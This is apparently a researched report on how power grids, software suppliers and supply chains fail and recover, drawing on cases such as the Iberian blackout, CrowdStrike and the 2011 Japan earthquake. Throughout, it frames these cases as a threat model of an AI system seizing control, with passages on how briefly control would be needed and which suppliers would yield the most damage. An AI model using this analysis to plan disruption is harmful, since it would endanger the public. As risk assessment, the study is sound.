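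In the half hour before the blackout, voltage, frequency and power flows twice began swinging back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with an agreed procedure that included reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These steps also reduced the current on many lines, which raised the voltage. Spanish operators had also disconnected some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

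At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits. Bialek and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, smaller ones supplying 208 MW drop out, and net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer trips in southern Spain, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
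| 12:33:16 | Solar plants supplying 727 MW trip |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants supplying 928 MW trip in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the Iberian grid is dead |

Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, and its loss also left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which tripped more plants. Many of Spain's lines were carrying too little power, unlike the overloaded lines in Ohio. Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers pushed the voltage still higher. The investigators found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

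Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, all the demand on their mainland grids, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The generation lost before the two countries' grids lost synchronism was only about a tenth of Spain's demand. ENTSO-E's *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal* (2026) notes that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage violation under the European system for classifying incidents.

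The panel found many interacting causes and no single root cause. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to rising voltage and absorbed less whenever they generated less. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the operator had asked for, and faced no penalty. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was still disconnected when the cascade began. Spain also allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, above the usual European limit of 420, and some plants were free to disconnect just above 435. Others tripped at lower voltages because their protective devices were set incorrectly. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the rules.

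Many plants shared bad settings, a common-mode failure that routine checks did not reveal. That morning the grid had passed the standard test of whether it could survive losing any one component, but that test does not cover many plants responding to the same high voltage within seconds of one another.

WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* quotes the panel as saying it could not explain some early trips, which may never be explained, because the plants' owners said they had no records of the faults. The panel did rule out one popular explanation, that Spain had too few heavy rotors to steady its frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that the two countries would have lost synchronism even with much more of the inertia that such rotors provide.

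The panel's job did not include deciding who was to blame. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, maintains in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) that the official reports show it did not fail. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, and it had announced no results when Bialek wrote in August. Bialek thinks Spain built wind and solar plants quickly but gave too little attention to adapting how it ran the grid. Portugal already used such plants to control voltage, and had no voltage trouble until the Spanish grid's collapse brought down its own.

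The collapse took less than 90 seconds, and UKERC reports that the last customers got their power back after about 17 hours. An AI system that caused a similar cascade would need to control systems for no more than a minute or two, so shutting it out in the third minute would be too late to prevent the blackout.

### Gas and electricity: Texas, 2021

A week of extreme cold in February 2021 left some Texans without power for far longer than anyone in Spain, although the Texas grid did not collapse. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint report by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability standards body NERC, found that an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was out of action on the Texas grid for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the grid's record winter demand. The cold affected more than 1,000 generating units across Texas and neighbouring regions.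 Of these, 57% burned gas, and their main difficulty was getting fuel, according to Utility Dive.

Gas-fired power stations need a steady flow of gas, and much of the equipment that extracts, processes and pumps gas needs electricity. When the cold disrupted both, each shortage made the other worse. Early on 15 February the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering load shedding, which reached 20,000 MW and cut power to some gas facilities. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, from an association of Minnesota utilities, explains that ERCOT had not expected this. Many of the gas facilities had not been identified as critical, so the investigators could not tell how many of the power cuts resulted from this feedback between gas and electricity shortages.

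Danziger and Barabási found no convincing evidence that cascades in a grid set off cascades in other infrastructures. The Texas blackout complicates that finding, because failures spread from gas to electricity and back. But the cold hit both systems at once, which may account for most of the damage, and the gas facilities lost power because people decided to shed load. A better list of critical customers would have weakened the feedback between the two systems without new pipes or power lines.

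Load shedding saved the grid, which NBC DFW reported came within minutes of an uncontrolled blackout. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. Protective devices could have started disconnecting many more power stations if it had stayed there for nine. If operators had lost their control room for those few minutes, they could not have ordered the cuts in time.

According to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, the power cuts affected over 4.5 million Texans and caused deaths, and the longest of them lasted four days. ERCOT had intended to rotate the outages among areas, but the shortage was so large that many areas stayed without power. Most power stations in Iberia could run as soon as the grid could take their output, but many in Texas were frozen or had no fuel, so keeping control of the grid was not enough to restore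 power there.

### Splitting a grid into islands

Disconnecting a failing region can protect the others. An *island* is a part of a grid that has lost its links to the rest and has to balance its own supply and demand. Islands can also form by accident, as they did on 4 November 2006, when the planned switch-off of a line in northern Germany overloaded the lines around it (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026, *SPARC*). Half an hour later those lines began to trip, and within 15 seconds the continental European grid had split into three. The islands survived, with load shedding, and operators reconnected them in less than 40 minutes.

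Whether an island survives depends on how closely its supply and demand match when it forms. An island that was importing a lot of power has to shed demand at once, and one that was exporting has to cut generation. Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025 both separated from the rest of the European grid and then blacked out.

Engineers can also plan where a grid will split. They choose lines where a cut would leave supply and demand roughly balanced on each side, and install devices that open those lines when the two sides fall out of step. Protective devices separated Spain from France at 12:33:21, too late to help Spain, but only a small area of south-western France lost power, and only briefly. Because such devices can act on local measurements, they could still work if an AI system had taken over a distant control room.

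However, isolation can make a grid harder to restart. The Texas grid has few connections to other states, so if it had collapsed in 2021, the blackout would probably not have spread far, but neighbours could have given little help with restarting it.

### Black start

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total shutdown, operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or restart without outside power, which is called a *black start*. They begin with the few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants or stations with their own diesel generators. One of these sends power down a line to start a second station, forming a small separate grid called an island, and operators connect customers to it a block at a time. If they connect too many at once, the frequency drops and the island may shut down, in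 which case they have to begin again. Once several islands are steady, operators match their frequencies and join them.

Spain and Portugal used both methods. France and Morocco supplied power to Spain, where operators set up three main restoration areas, according to Power Magazine. In Portugal, black-start islands helped restore the grid, Power Peak Digest reports. Black-start attempts failed in several Spanish regions, so operators restored power there from neighbouring regions. Some stations were hard to start, and renewable plants that could not be controlled remotely destabilised the small islands. Portugal's grid was fully working at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. Klaus Kaschnitz, who helped lead the expert panel, called the recovery "quite rapid" in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

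Some local grid companies and power stations also lost their phone systems, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021) describes the underlying problem as a loop, in which the communication network needs power from the grid and the grid cannot run without the network. It proposes a temporary network that crews could set up after a cyberattack, linking healthy equipment and excluding anything an attacker might still control. The Iberian panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup power for phone and data links that do not depend on public networks, as well as realistic black-start tests every three years.

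Operators restored power in Iberia in 2025 using computers they trusted. After an AI takeover, they would first have to check the computers or work without them. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and worked the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. That is encouraging, but the affected area was much smaller than Iberia and the rest of Ukraine's grid was still running, so crews did not have to attempt a black start.

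### Services that failed as backup power ran out

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk for network engineers less than three weeks after the blackout, listed what failed in Iberia and when. Beck Peccoz spoke for ESpanix, a Spanish company that runs exchange points where internet networks connect, so the list is probably more reliable on telecommunications than on hospitals.

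| When it failed | Services |
|---|---|
| At once | Trains, trams, metros, lifts, traffic lights, electronic payments, and telecommunications equipment without batteries |
| After about two to four hours | Mobile data, then mobile calls |
| Later in the day | Small data centres, regional television and radio |
| Kept working | Airports, hospitals, water supply, national broadcasters, the core of the internet, all but one of the main data centres |

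Services in the first row had little or no buffer. The blackout stranded passengers on trains. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) reported two days later that shops could take only cash, and that people without it could not easily get any because cash machines were also failing.

Mobile networks failed in stages. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, used background signal readings from phones to estimate the share of users with no service. It was below 0.5% before the blackout and about 12% on the worst-affected network two hours in. It then grew more slowly for a while, probably because the remaining masts had batteries for four to six hours. As these batteries ran down, a second wave of failures followed, and between 21:00 and 22:00 more than half of users across large parts of Spain had no signal.

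Spreading backup power across many masts seems to have helped. At the worst point, Vodafone customers were about half as likely as Orange customers to have lost service. Kehoe infers that Vodafone had modest batteries at most of its masts, while Orange had large ones at a few. The gap between operators was wider in Portugal. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) reports that MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries, kept large parts of its network running, while more than 90% of Digi's customers had no service for over a day.

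Phone service generally returned when the power did, but not always. Movistar, which serves more of rural Spain, took almost a day and a half to bring the share of customers without service below 2%, about twice as long as Spain took to restore the grid. Kehoe suggests that many rural masts rely on generators that somebody has to visit.

Losing phone service made other problems harder to deal with. In Portugal, callers on fixed lines had great difficulty reaching the emergency number, though calls got through wherever at least one mobile network still had a signal, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). The emergency services also had trouble reaching one another, and within days the government ordered a study on urgently replacing their communications network. ESpanix had a satellite phone for such emergencies, but it was useless because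 everyone its staff might have called was offline.

Internet traffic at the four largest Iberian exchange points fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, mainly because homes and offices had lost power. The exchanges stayed on. *What Happens to the Internet When the Power Goes Out*, from the German research centre emergenCITY, reports that some backup generators at one large data centre later failed, which disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout itself had. The disruption also reached Morocco, whose grid was unaffected. Some Moroccan networks send most of their international traffic through Spain, and Kehoe found that popular websites took over 20% longer to load in Morocco than a week earlier.

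Diesel generators lasted longer than batteries, but they needed refuelling. The industry standard requires a data centre to store enough fuel for 12 hours at full load. Shreedhar and colleagues note that a Spanish centre with only that much could have shut down four hours before the grid returned. More fuel was hard to get because filling stations were out of service and tankers were stuck in traffic. One small data centre in Madrid ran its only generator on fuel drained from employees' cars, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power came back. A public water company needed a police escort to get its tanker to its operations centre. The water stayed on, but the supply was closer to failing than its place in the table suggests. Hospitals would have faced similar difficulty getting fuel if the blackout had lasted a second day.

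### Intact and destroyed equipment

Iberia recovered from the blackout within a day largely because protective devices had disconnected its power stations and lines before they were damaged. In January 2026, Storm Kristin knocked out telephone and internet services in Portugal. *Restoration of communications 'remains complex'* (lisboeta.news, 2026) reported that the communications regulator warned repairs would take longer than after the blackout because the storm had destroyed equipment. The regulator first expected repairs to take a few more days, but later warned that fixed-line problems in the affected regions could last until mid-June, more than four months after the storm.

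The slowest part of a grid to replace is usually a large transformer, which raises voltage for long-distance transmission or lowers it for local use. Manufacturers design each one for a particular project and test it individually, according to CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the delivery time in the United States in 2021 at about 50 weeks. By mid-2025, EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* reports, the average was 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. The smaller transformers that serve neighbourhoods took about 30 weeks. In May 2026, pv magazine cited analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years, with data centres and power developers competing for the same factory slots.

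Utilities can restore power without waiting four years for a new transformer. Grids have spare capacity, utilities keep some spare units and can move others, and a government could put an emergency order at the front of the queue. Losing one transformer might cut nobody off for long. If a region lost many, though, the spares might not fit or might run out, and operators could have to ration electricity through rolling blackouts until new units arrived.

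If an AI system only switched equipment off, engineers could restart the grid, as they did in Iberia in 2025. To cause an outage lasting months, it would have to destroy equipment that is hard to replace, despite protective devices designed to prevent such damage. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 cut power to whole regions without destroying large transformers on the scale needed for a months-long outage, so they are good evidence for an outage of hours or days but very little evidence for one of months.

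## Communications and shared software

Software failures rarely destroy equipment, so recovery seldom has to wait for replacements to be manufactured, as it might after the loss of many large transformers. But software failures can reach much further than a blackout. A faulty program can stop computers on every continent within the same hour, in airlines, hospitals and banks that have no dealings with one another.

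### Shared suppliers

Unrelated organisations can fail together because they rely on the same suppliers. Most rent servers from a cloud provider, check passwords through an identity service, connect their offices over a telecommunications network and protect their computers with a security product. In each of these markets, a few suppliers serve most large customers. A failure at the cloud provider stops the programs running there. If the identity service fails, nobody can log in, even if the programs still work. Security products need deep access to a computer to catch intruders, so they can stop the whole machine.

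Sharing a supplier affects which customers fail together more than how often each one fails. Suppose ten hospitals each run their own records system, and each system is down one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never be down on the same day. If all ten move to a provider that is down one day in 2,000, each hospital has half as many outages, but every outage affects all ten, and none can take the others' patients. Moving makes sense for each hospital, even though it exposes the region to common-mode failure.

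Organisations don't always know which suppliers they share. In July 2022 a mistake during an upgrade at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, flooded its central routers with data and cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Even shops that used other internet companies could not take debit cards. They had a second-order dependency on Rogers through Interac, which runs Canada's debit network. Rogers' engineers were slow to find the fault, partly because the network they used to manage their equipment depended on the one that had failed.

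### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services

On 27 June 2017, malicious code known as NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. The US and British governments blamed Russian military hackers. The attackers had taken over the servers that distributed updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. Once inside a company, the code copied itself from one computer to the next, using a weakness in Windows and passwords left in each computer's memory. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the attack brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

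The code spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies. According to Greenberg, the Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa. Staff at its headquarters ran from room to room unplugging machines, but disconnecting the company's global network took more than two hours, far too long to contain it. Maersk kept the records of its users and their access rights on about 150 servers that backed one another up. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut.

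Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. In the meantime they handled cargo by hand, and lorries queued outside port terminals where workers could not look up containers. The company estimated its loss at up to $300 million.

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a worldwide computer failure. Its product runs in the core of Windows and receives frequent small updates that describe new kinds of attack. One of these updates made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in a special mode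 and delete the faulty file, often after looking up a long key to unlock the disk. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of the computers running its product were back online by 25 July, six days after it withdrew the update.

This common-mode failure then started a cascade at Delta Air Lines. Computers failed at several US airlines that morning, but most of the airlines were flying close to normally within a few days. At Delta, the program that assigns crews to flights restarted with too large a backlog of changes to catch up, so the company could not match its available pilots to its aircraft. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million. CrowdStrike has blamed Delta's systems for the length of the delay.

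The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 20 October 2025 began when two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other while updating the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia, leaving the address blank. Neither an attack nor new software set off the failure. The database was undamaged, but other programs could no longer find it. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours.

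By then the fault had spread inside AWS. The system that manages its physical servers used the database to keep track of them. When the database came back, that system tried to renew its records of so many servers at once that it stalled, and engineers had no established procedure for restarting it. Later, new servers started up before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks marked some working servers as faulty and took them out of service. AWS needed about 15 hours to return to normal. Customers of British banks, Snapchat users and people trying to reach the UK tax authority's website had trouble that day.

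| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack through a hijacked software update | Faulty security update | Two automatic programs interfering with each other |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes within a company's network | 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes | Minutes for the first services, hours for later ones |
| Reach | Companies with network links to Ukraine | Windows computers running one product | Users of one group of data centres, and their customers |
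| Estimated cost | $10 billion worldwide | $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses |
| Repair | Ten days to reinstall Maersk's computers | Six days to bring back 97% of computers | About 15 hours |

The cost estimates come from the White House for NotPetya, the insurer Parametrix for CrowdStrike and the risk modeller CyberCube for AWS. They cover different kinds of loss, so they give only a rough ranking. Repair times depended on the kind of damage. NotPetya erased computers, so staff had to rebuild them. CrowdStrike's update left the data intact but stopped computers from starting, so most needed a short visit from a technician. At AWS the servers still worked, and engineers could fix everything remotely.

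The three failures also spread differently. NotPetya cascaded from one machine to another, so Maersk could have saved many machines by disconnecting them sooner. Disconnecting computers from each other would not have helped CrowdStrike's customers, because each computer received the file directly from the company. Any computer that was off for those 78 minutes was safe.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

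In November 2026 several large American organisations had outages within six days. Most of the figures below come from *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) and, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

| Organisation | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
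| Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | 23 hours 50 minutes, 12 to 13 November | Dormant software defect that appeared under heavy load |
| FAA (air traffic control) | Departures halted for about 4 hours 45 minutes on 13 November; about 12,462 flights cancelled | Flood of messages from routers, still under investigation |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some transactions delayed; normal later on 16 November | Software bug in the bank's own hardware |
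| National Security Agency (NSA) | About three days of intermittent trouble from 17 November | Planned maintenance |

The Microsoft 365 outage combined a common-mode failure with a cascade. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a July update had put the same defect on the servers that connect users to their email. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines, where the defect caused less trouble. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three ordinary conditions that coincided on 12 November: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams meeting software had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak.

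Nearly 14% of capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual even before the Teams traffic arrived. When one stopped responding, its traffic moved to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect. Motter and Lai's overload model works the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Restarting them didn't help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. The defect was months old, so engineers couldn't fix it by undoing the latest change and had to write a new update. After users could reach their mailboxes, Microsoft spent another 12 hours monitoring the service and clearing delayed email before declaring the incident over, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

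At about 3:30 p.m. New York time on 13 November, the FAA's network started receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. Early findings pointed to two sites, a radar in Texas and a radio station in Arkansas where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris had blocked both sites. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. after the longest halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of that day's cancellations.

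L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible and that replacing a copper circuit with fibre made the problem worse. The router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Both companies have an interest in the outcome of the inquiry. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who said it had reached no final conclusion.

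The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, had trouble with its classified internal network but said its most important capabilities kept working. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency closed its headquarters to most staff on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day, because logins strained the network most. Engineers restarting a power grid similarly reconnect customers in blocks to avoid overloading it. The network appeared to be fixed by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

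### Whether the outages had a common cause

Simultaneous failures can be a cascade, a common-mode failure or a coincidence. To establish a cascade, investigators would need to show how one outage caused the next, and nobody has published such an explanation linking the four organisations. Microsoft's outage had ended more than four hours before the FAA's began, and the two have separate technical explanations. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that US officials said there was "zero" indication of a link or of malicious action.

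Some disruption spread on a smaller scale. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected but that transactions involving another financial institution could be delayed. On 16 November, a hacker inserted malicious code into some customers' projects at the software company Optimizely. This attack came in the middle of the cluster but was apparently unrelated to the other incidents.

Some members of Congress think the outages did have something in common. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, which organisations then hurry to repair, or *patch*, before attackers can use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress that these hurried patches had caused the outages. The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about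 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws found by one of Anthropic's models, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*.

The evidence for this explanation is strongest for the NSA, because the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to maintenance on PHP, a common programming language. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* adds that several other sources blamed patches for flaws in PHP. But Matishak reports that nobody had publicly established whether AI found the flaw. For the banks, the evidence comes from The Washington Sun's three unnamed sources and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who may all have relied on the same private briefings. JPMorgan mentioned only a bug.

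The explanation does not fit the other two outages well. Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, so a rush in November could not have introduced it, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old wiring. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) describes growing agreement that patching contributed, but the officials who testified on 18 November did not say that AI had found the flaws.

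The official finding and the patching explanation can both be right, because pressure to patch makes mistakes more frequent everywhere without connecting one mistake to another. If serious outages happen independently, at an average of one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has five or more is about 17%. If hurried repairs double the average to two a week, the chance rises to about 94%, although no outage has caused any other. A cluster like November's is therefore weak evidence of a cascade and somewhat better evidence that outages have become more common.

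*Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that officials and AI experts expect the disruption to continue for months as AI exposes weaknesses in old systems. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini he expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems.

### Disruption caused by defensive measures

Much of the disruption in November came from people trying to prevent harm. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the halt to departures as a precaution. Controllers could not rely on their network, so the agency accepted the cancellations to avoid a risk of collisions. Workday, which runs personnel and payroll software for other companies, found that a problem in its disaster-recovery system had left some data inconsistent, and took a whole group of customers' systems out of service while it investigated.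 An organisation that discovered an AI system in its network would face similar choices, and might have to make them before it knew how far the intrusion went.

Testing a patch for a week leaves a known flaw open to attackers, who now have AI tools that can find it, but installing the patch the same day may break something else. Steinhauer compares urgent patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair when the patch works, but a faulty patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

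Delaying updates has also caused harm. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows weakness it exploited, but many companies had not installed the patch on all their computers. Installing it would not have been enough, because the code could also use stolen passwords to spread to patched computers. CrowdStrike made the opposite mistake by sending its update to all customers at once. It did this because protection against new attacks is urgent, but it meant that the crashes could not be noticed in a small group first.

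### Repair time after a brief seizure

An AI system that seized a software supplier's update servers could reach the supplier's customers within minutes, as the hackers did through M.E.Doc. Once somebody noticed, they could stop further copies just as quickly, although the FAA's case suggests that finding the source may take hours. How long the outage lasted would then depend mostly on how many computers needed fixing and how much work each one required.

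Suppose the AI system controls the update servers for an hour and sends out a file that stops 20,000 of one company's computers from starting. If each computer takes a technician 15 minutes to repair and the company has 50 technicians, repairs take 100 hours, or more than 12 eight-hour shifts. If staff can repair nine in ten remotely, the remaining 2,000 take only ten hours. Cutting the AI system off after 30 minutes would make no difference if every computer had already received the file.

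Staff also have to restore some computers before others. Maersk could not rebuild its network properly until it had recovered its user records from a server in Ghana, where a copy had survived only by luck. A backup that stays disconnected serves the same purpose more reliably. Without any clean copy, staff would have to recreate the records, which could take far longer than reinstalling the machines. After a takeover, they may also have to check the computers that still work, which they could leave alone after an accident.

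These cases suggest that an hour or two of control over a supplier, even one the public has never heard of, could cause an outage of days or weeks. They don't suggest that whole industries would be down for many months, because hardware survived, most organisations had usable copies of their data, and staff could often work by hand in the meantime.

Releasing updates in stages would reduce the damage. CrowdStrike adopted this practice after its faulty update in 2024 stopped 8.5 million computers. If the update had gone first to 1% of those computers and the fault had been caught there, it would have stopped about 85,000. An AI system that controlled the supplier's release process could skip the stages, so customers are safer if they can also delay updates themselves. However, delaying every update by three days leaves them exposed to known flaws for three days longer. One compromise is for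 an organisation to update different groups of computers on different days, so that some are always running the previous version.

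## Supply chains and logistics

An AI system that held a port's booking system or a warehouse's refrigeration for a few hours could cause shortages that continue after the computers are working again, because restoring a computer from a backup does not replace spoiled meat or deliver missing car parts. Their severity would depend mainly on how much stock the affected businesses held and whether they could buy elsewhere.

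### How a missing input stops production

In late February 2022, Kojima Industries, a Japanese maker of plastic car parts, found that hackers had broken into its computers. Toyota depended on Kojima and kept very few parts in stock. On 1 March, Toyota stopped all 14 of its factories in Japan for a day, which reduced output by about 13,000 cars.

The price of an input is a poor guide to the damage a shortage of it can do. Suppose a £20,000 car needs a £5 clip. A shortage of 1,000 clips, worth £5,000, holds up £20 million of cars. But if another clip fits, or the factory has a month's supply, the shortage costs almost nothing.

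The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 damaged the only factory making Xirallic, a glittery paint pigment, and a Renesas plant that made a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars. Carmakers stopped taking orders for some colours, but buyers could choose others. A car designed around one of the Renesas chips cannot use a different chip without months of work, so car factories far from the earthquake slowed down or stopped. The Renesas plant restarted in June. Toyota later had its suppliers hold two to six months' stock of chips.

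### The input-output relation

The economist Wassily Leontief devised the standard way to calculate how much industries need from one another. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use and what final buyers, such as households, want.

Suppose an economy has two industries, fuel and steel. Making £1 of steel takes 50p of fuel, and making £1 of fuel takes 20p of steel. If final buyers want £50 million of fuel and £80 million of steel a day, the outputs F and S must satisfy:

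F = 0.5S + 50

S = 0.2F + 80

The steel and fuel industries each have to produce £100 million a day. If final buyers want another £9 million of steel, steel output has to rise by £10 million and fuel output by £5 million, because each industry needs more from the other.

Now suppose an AI system disables part of the fuel industry, so that it can produce only £80 million a day. Nobody has any stock. The result depends on who goes short:

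| £ million a day | Normal | Steelmakers go short | Households go short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel produced | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Fuel for steelmakers | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Fuel for households | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Steel produced | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Steel left for final buyers | 80 | 44 | 84 |

A fuel loss of £20 million a day causes a steel loss of £40 million if steelmakers go short, but no steel loss if households go short instead. Governments can therefore limit the damage by deciding who gets a scarce input, as long as they know which users supply everyone else. In Texas in 2021, grid operators cut power to gas facilities partly because nobody had told them those facilities were critical.

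The calculation assumes that firms hold no stocks and cannot change the inputs they use. It therefore overstates the damage in the first days of a shortage, when firms can draw on their stocks, and again after some months, when they have found other suppliers or redesigned their products. It is most accurate in between, after stocks run out and before firms find replacements.

### Why local shocks don't average out

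A large economy has hundreds of industries, and in any month output rises in some and falls in others. If the industries were independent and of equal size, these changes would mostly cancel. With n industries, the typical percentage fluctuation in total output would be 1/√n times that of a single industry. If a hundred industries each varied by 10%, total output would vary by only 1%.

Daron Acemoglu, Vasco Carvalho and colleagues showed in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012) why this reasoning can fail. In their model, a widely used supplier passes its own bad month to all its customers, who then have a bad month together. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019), reviewing the research that followed, set out when shocks to single firms or industries can become national ones. In the simplest case the national fluctuation is

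σ√(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

where σ is the fluctuation in one industry's productivity and each v is an industry's sales divided by national income. If 100 industries each have sales equal to 1% of national income, the square root is 0.1 and the national fluctuation is 1%, as before. If one of them instead supplies all the others and has sales equal to 30% of national income, the square root is about 0.32 and the national fluctuation more than triples.

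Acemoglu and colleagues found that a few US industries supply a great many others, and that many industries with no direct connection share a supplier further back. Their estimates imply that economy-wide fluctuations shrink no faster than about n^−0.15 as the number of industries, n, grows. With 400 industries, fluctuations would shrink by at most about 60%, compared with 95% if the industries were independent and equal in size.

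The formula still measures an industry's importance by its sales, so it would rate the £5 clip as trivial. Sales are a reasonable approximation for small shocks but a bad one for large shocks. In 2019, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi illustrated the difference with the oil shocks of the 1970s. Oil made up a little under 2% of world output by value, so the sales rule implied that a 13% cut in supply would reduce output by about 0.2%. When they allowed for how hard oil was to replace, their estimate rose to about 0.6%.

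An AI system would do the most harm per hour of control by taking over a supplier with many customers and no close substitute. Neither the supplier's size nor its prices would be a reliable way to identify it.

### Measured losses from natural disasters

Natural disasters provide the best measurements of how far a supplier's troubles spread, because they strike firms regardless of how well those firms were doing. The 2011 earthquake in Japan is the best-studied case. In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) used records from a Japanese credit-reporting agency in which hundreds of thousands of firms name their main suppliers and customers. They compared firms outside the disaster area that traded with firms inside it against firms with more distant connections or none. This comparison helps separate supply-chain effects from those of the power shortages after the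 Fukushima nuclear accident, which slowed business across much of eastern Japan regardless of who a firm's suppliers were.

In the year after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, sales growth fell by between three and four percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, and by about three points at firms with a customer there. Growth also fell at firms two and three links away in the supply chain. Firms with partners in the disaster area tended to start trading with new partners. The four worst-affected prefectures produced less than 5% of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. This national figure is less certain than the firm-level losses, which come from direct comparison, because it also depends on a model of how the whole economy responds.

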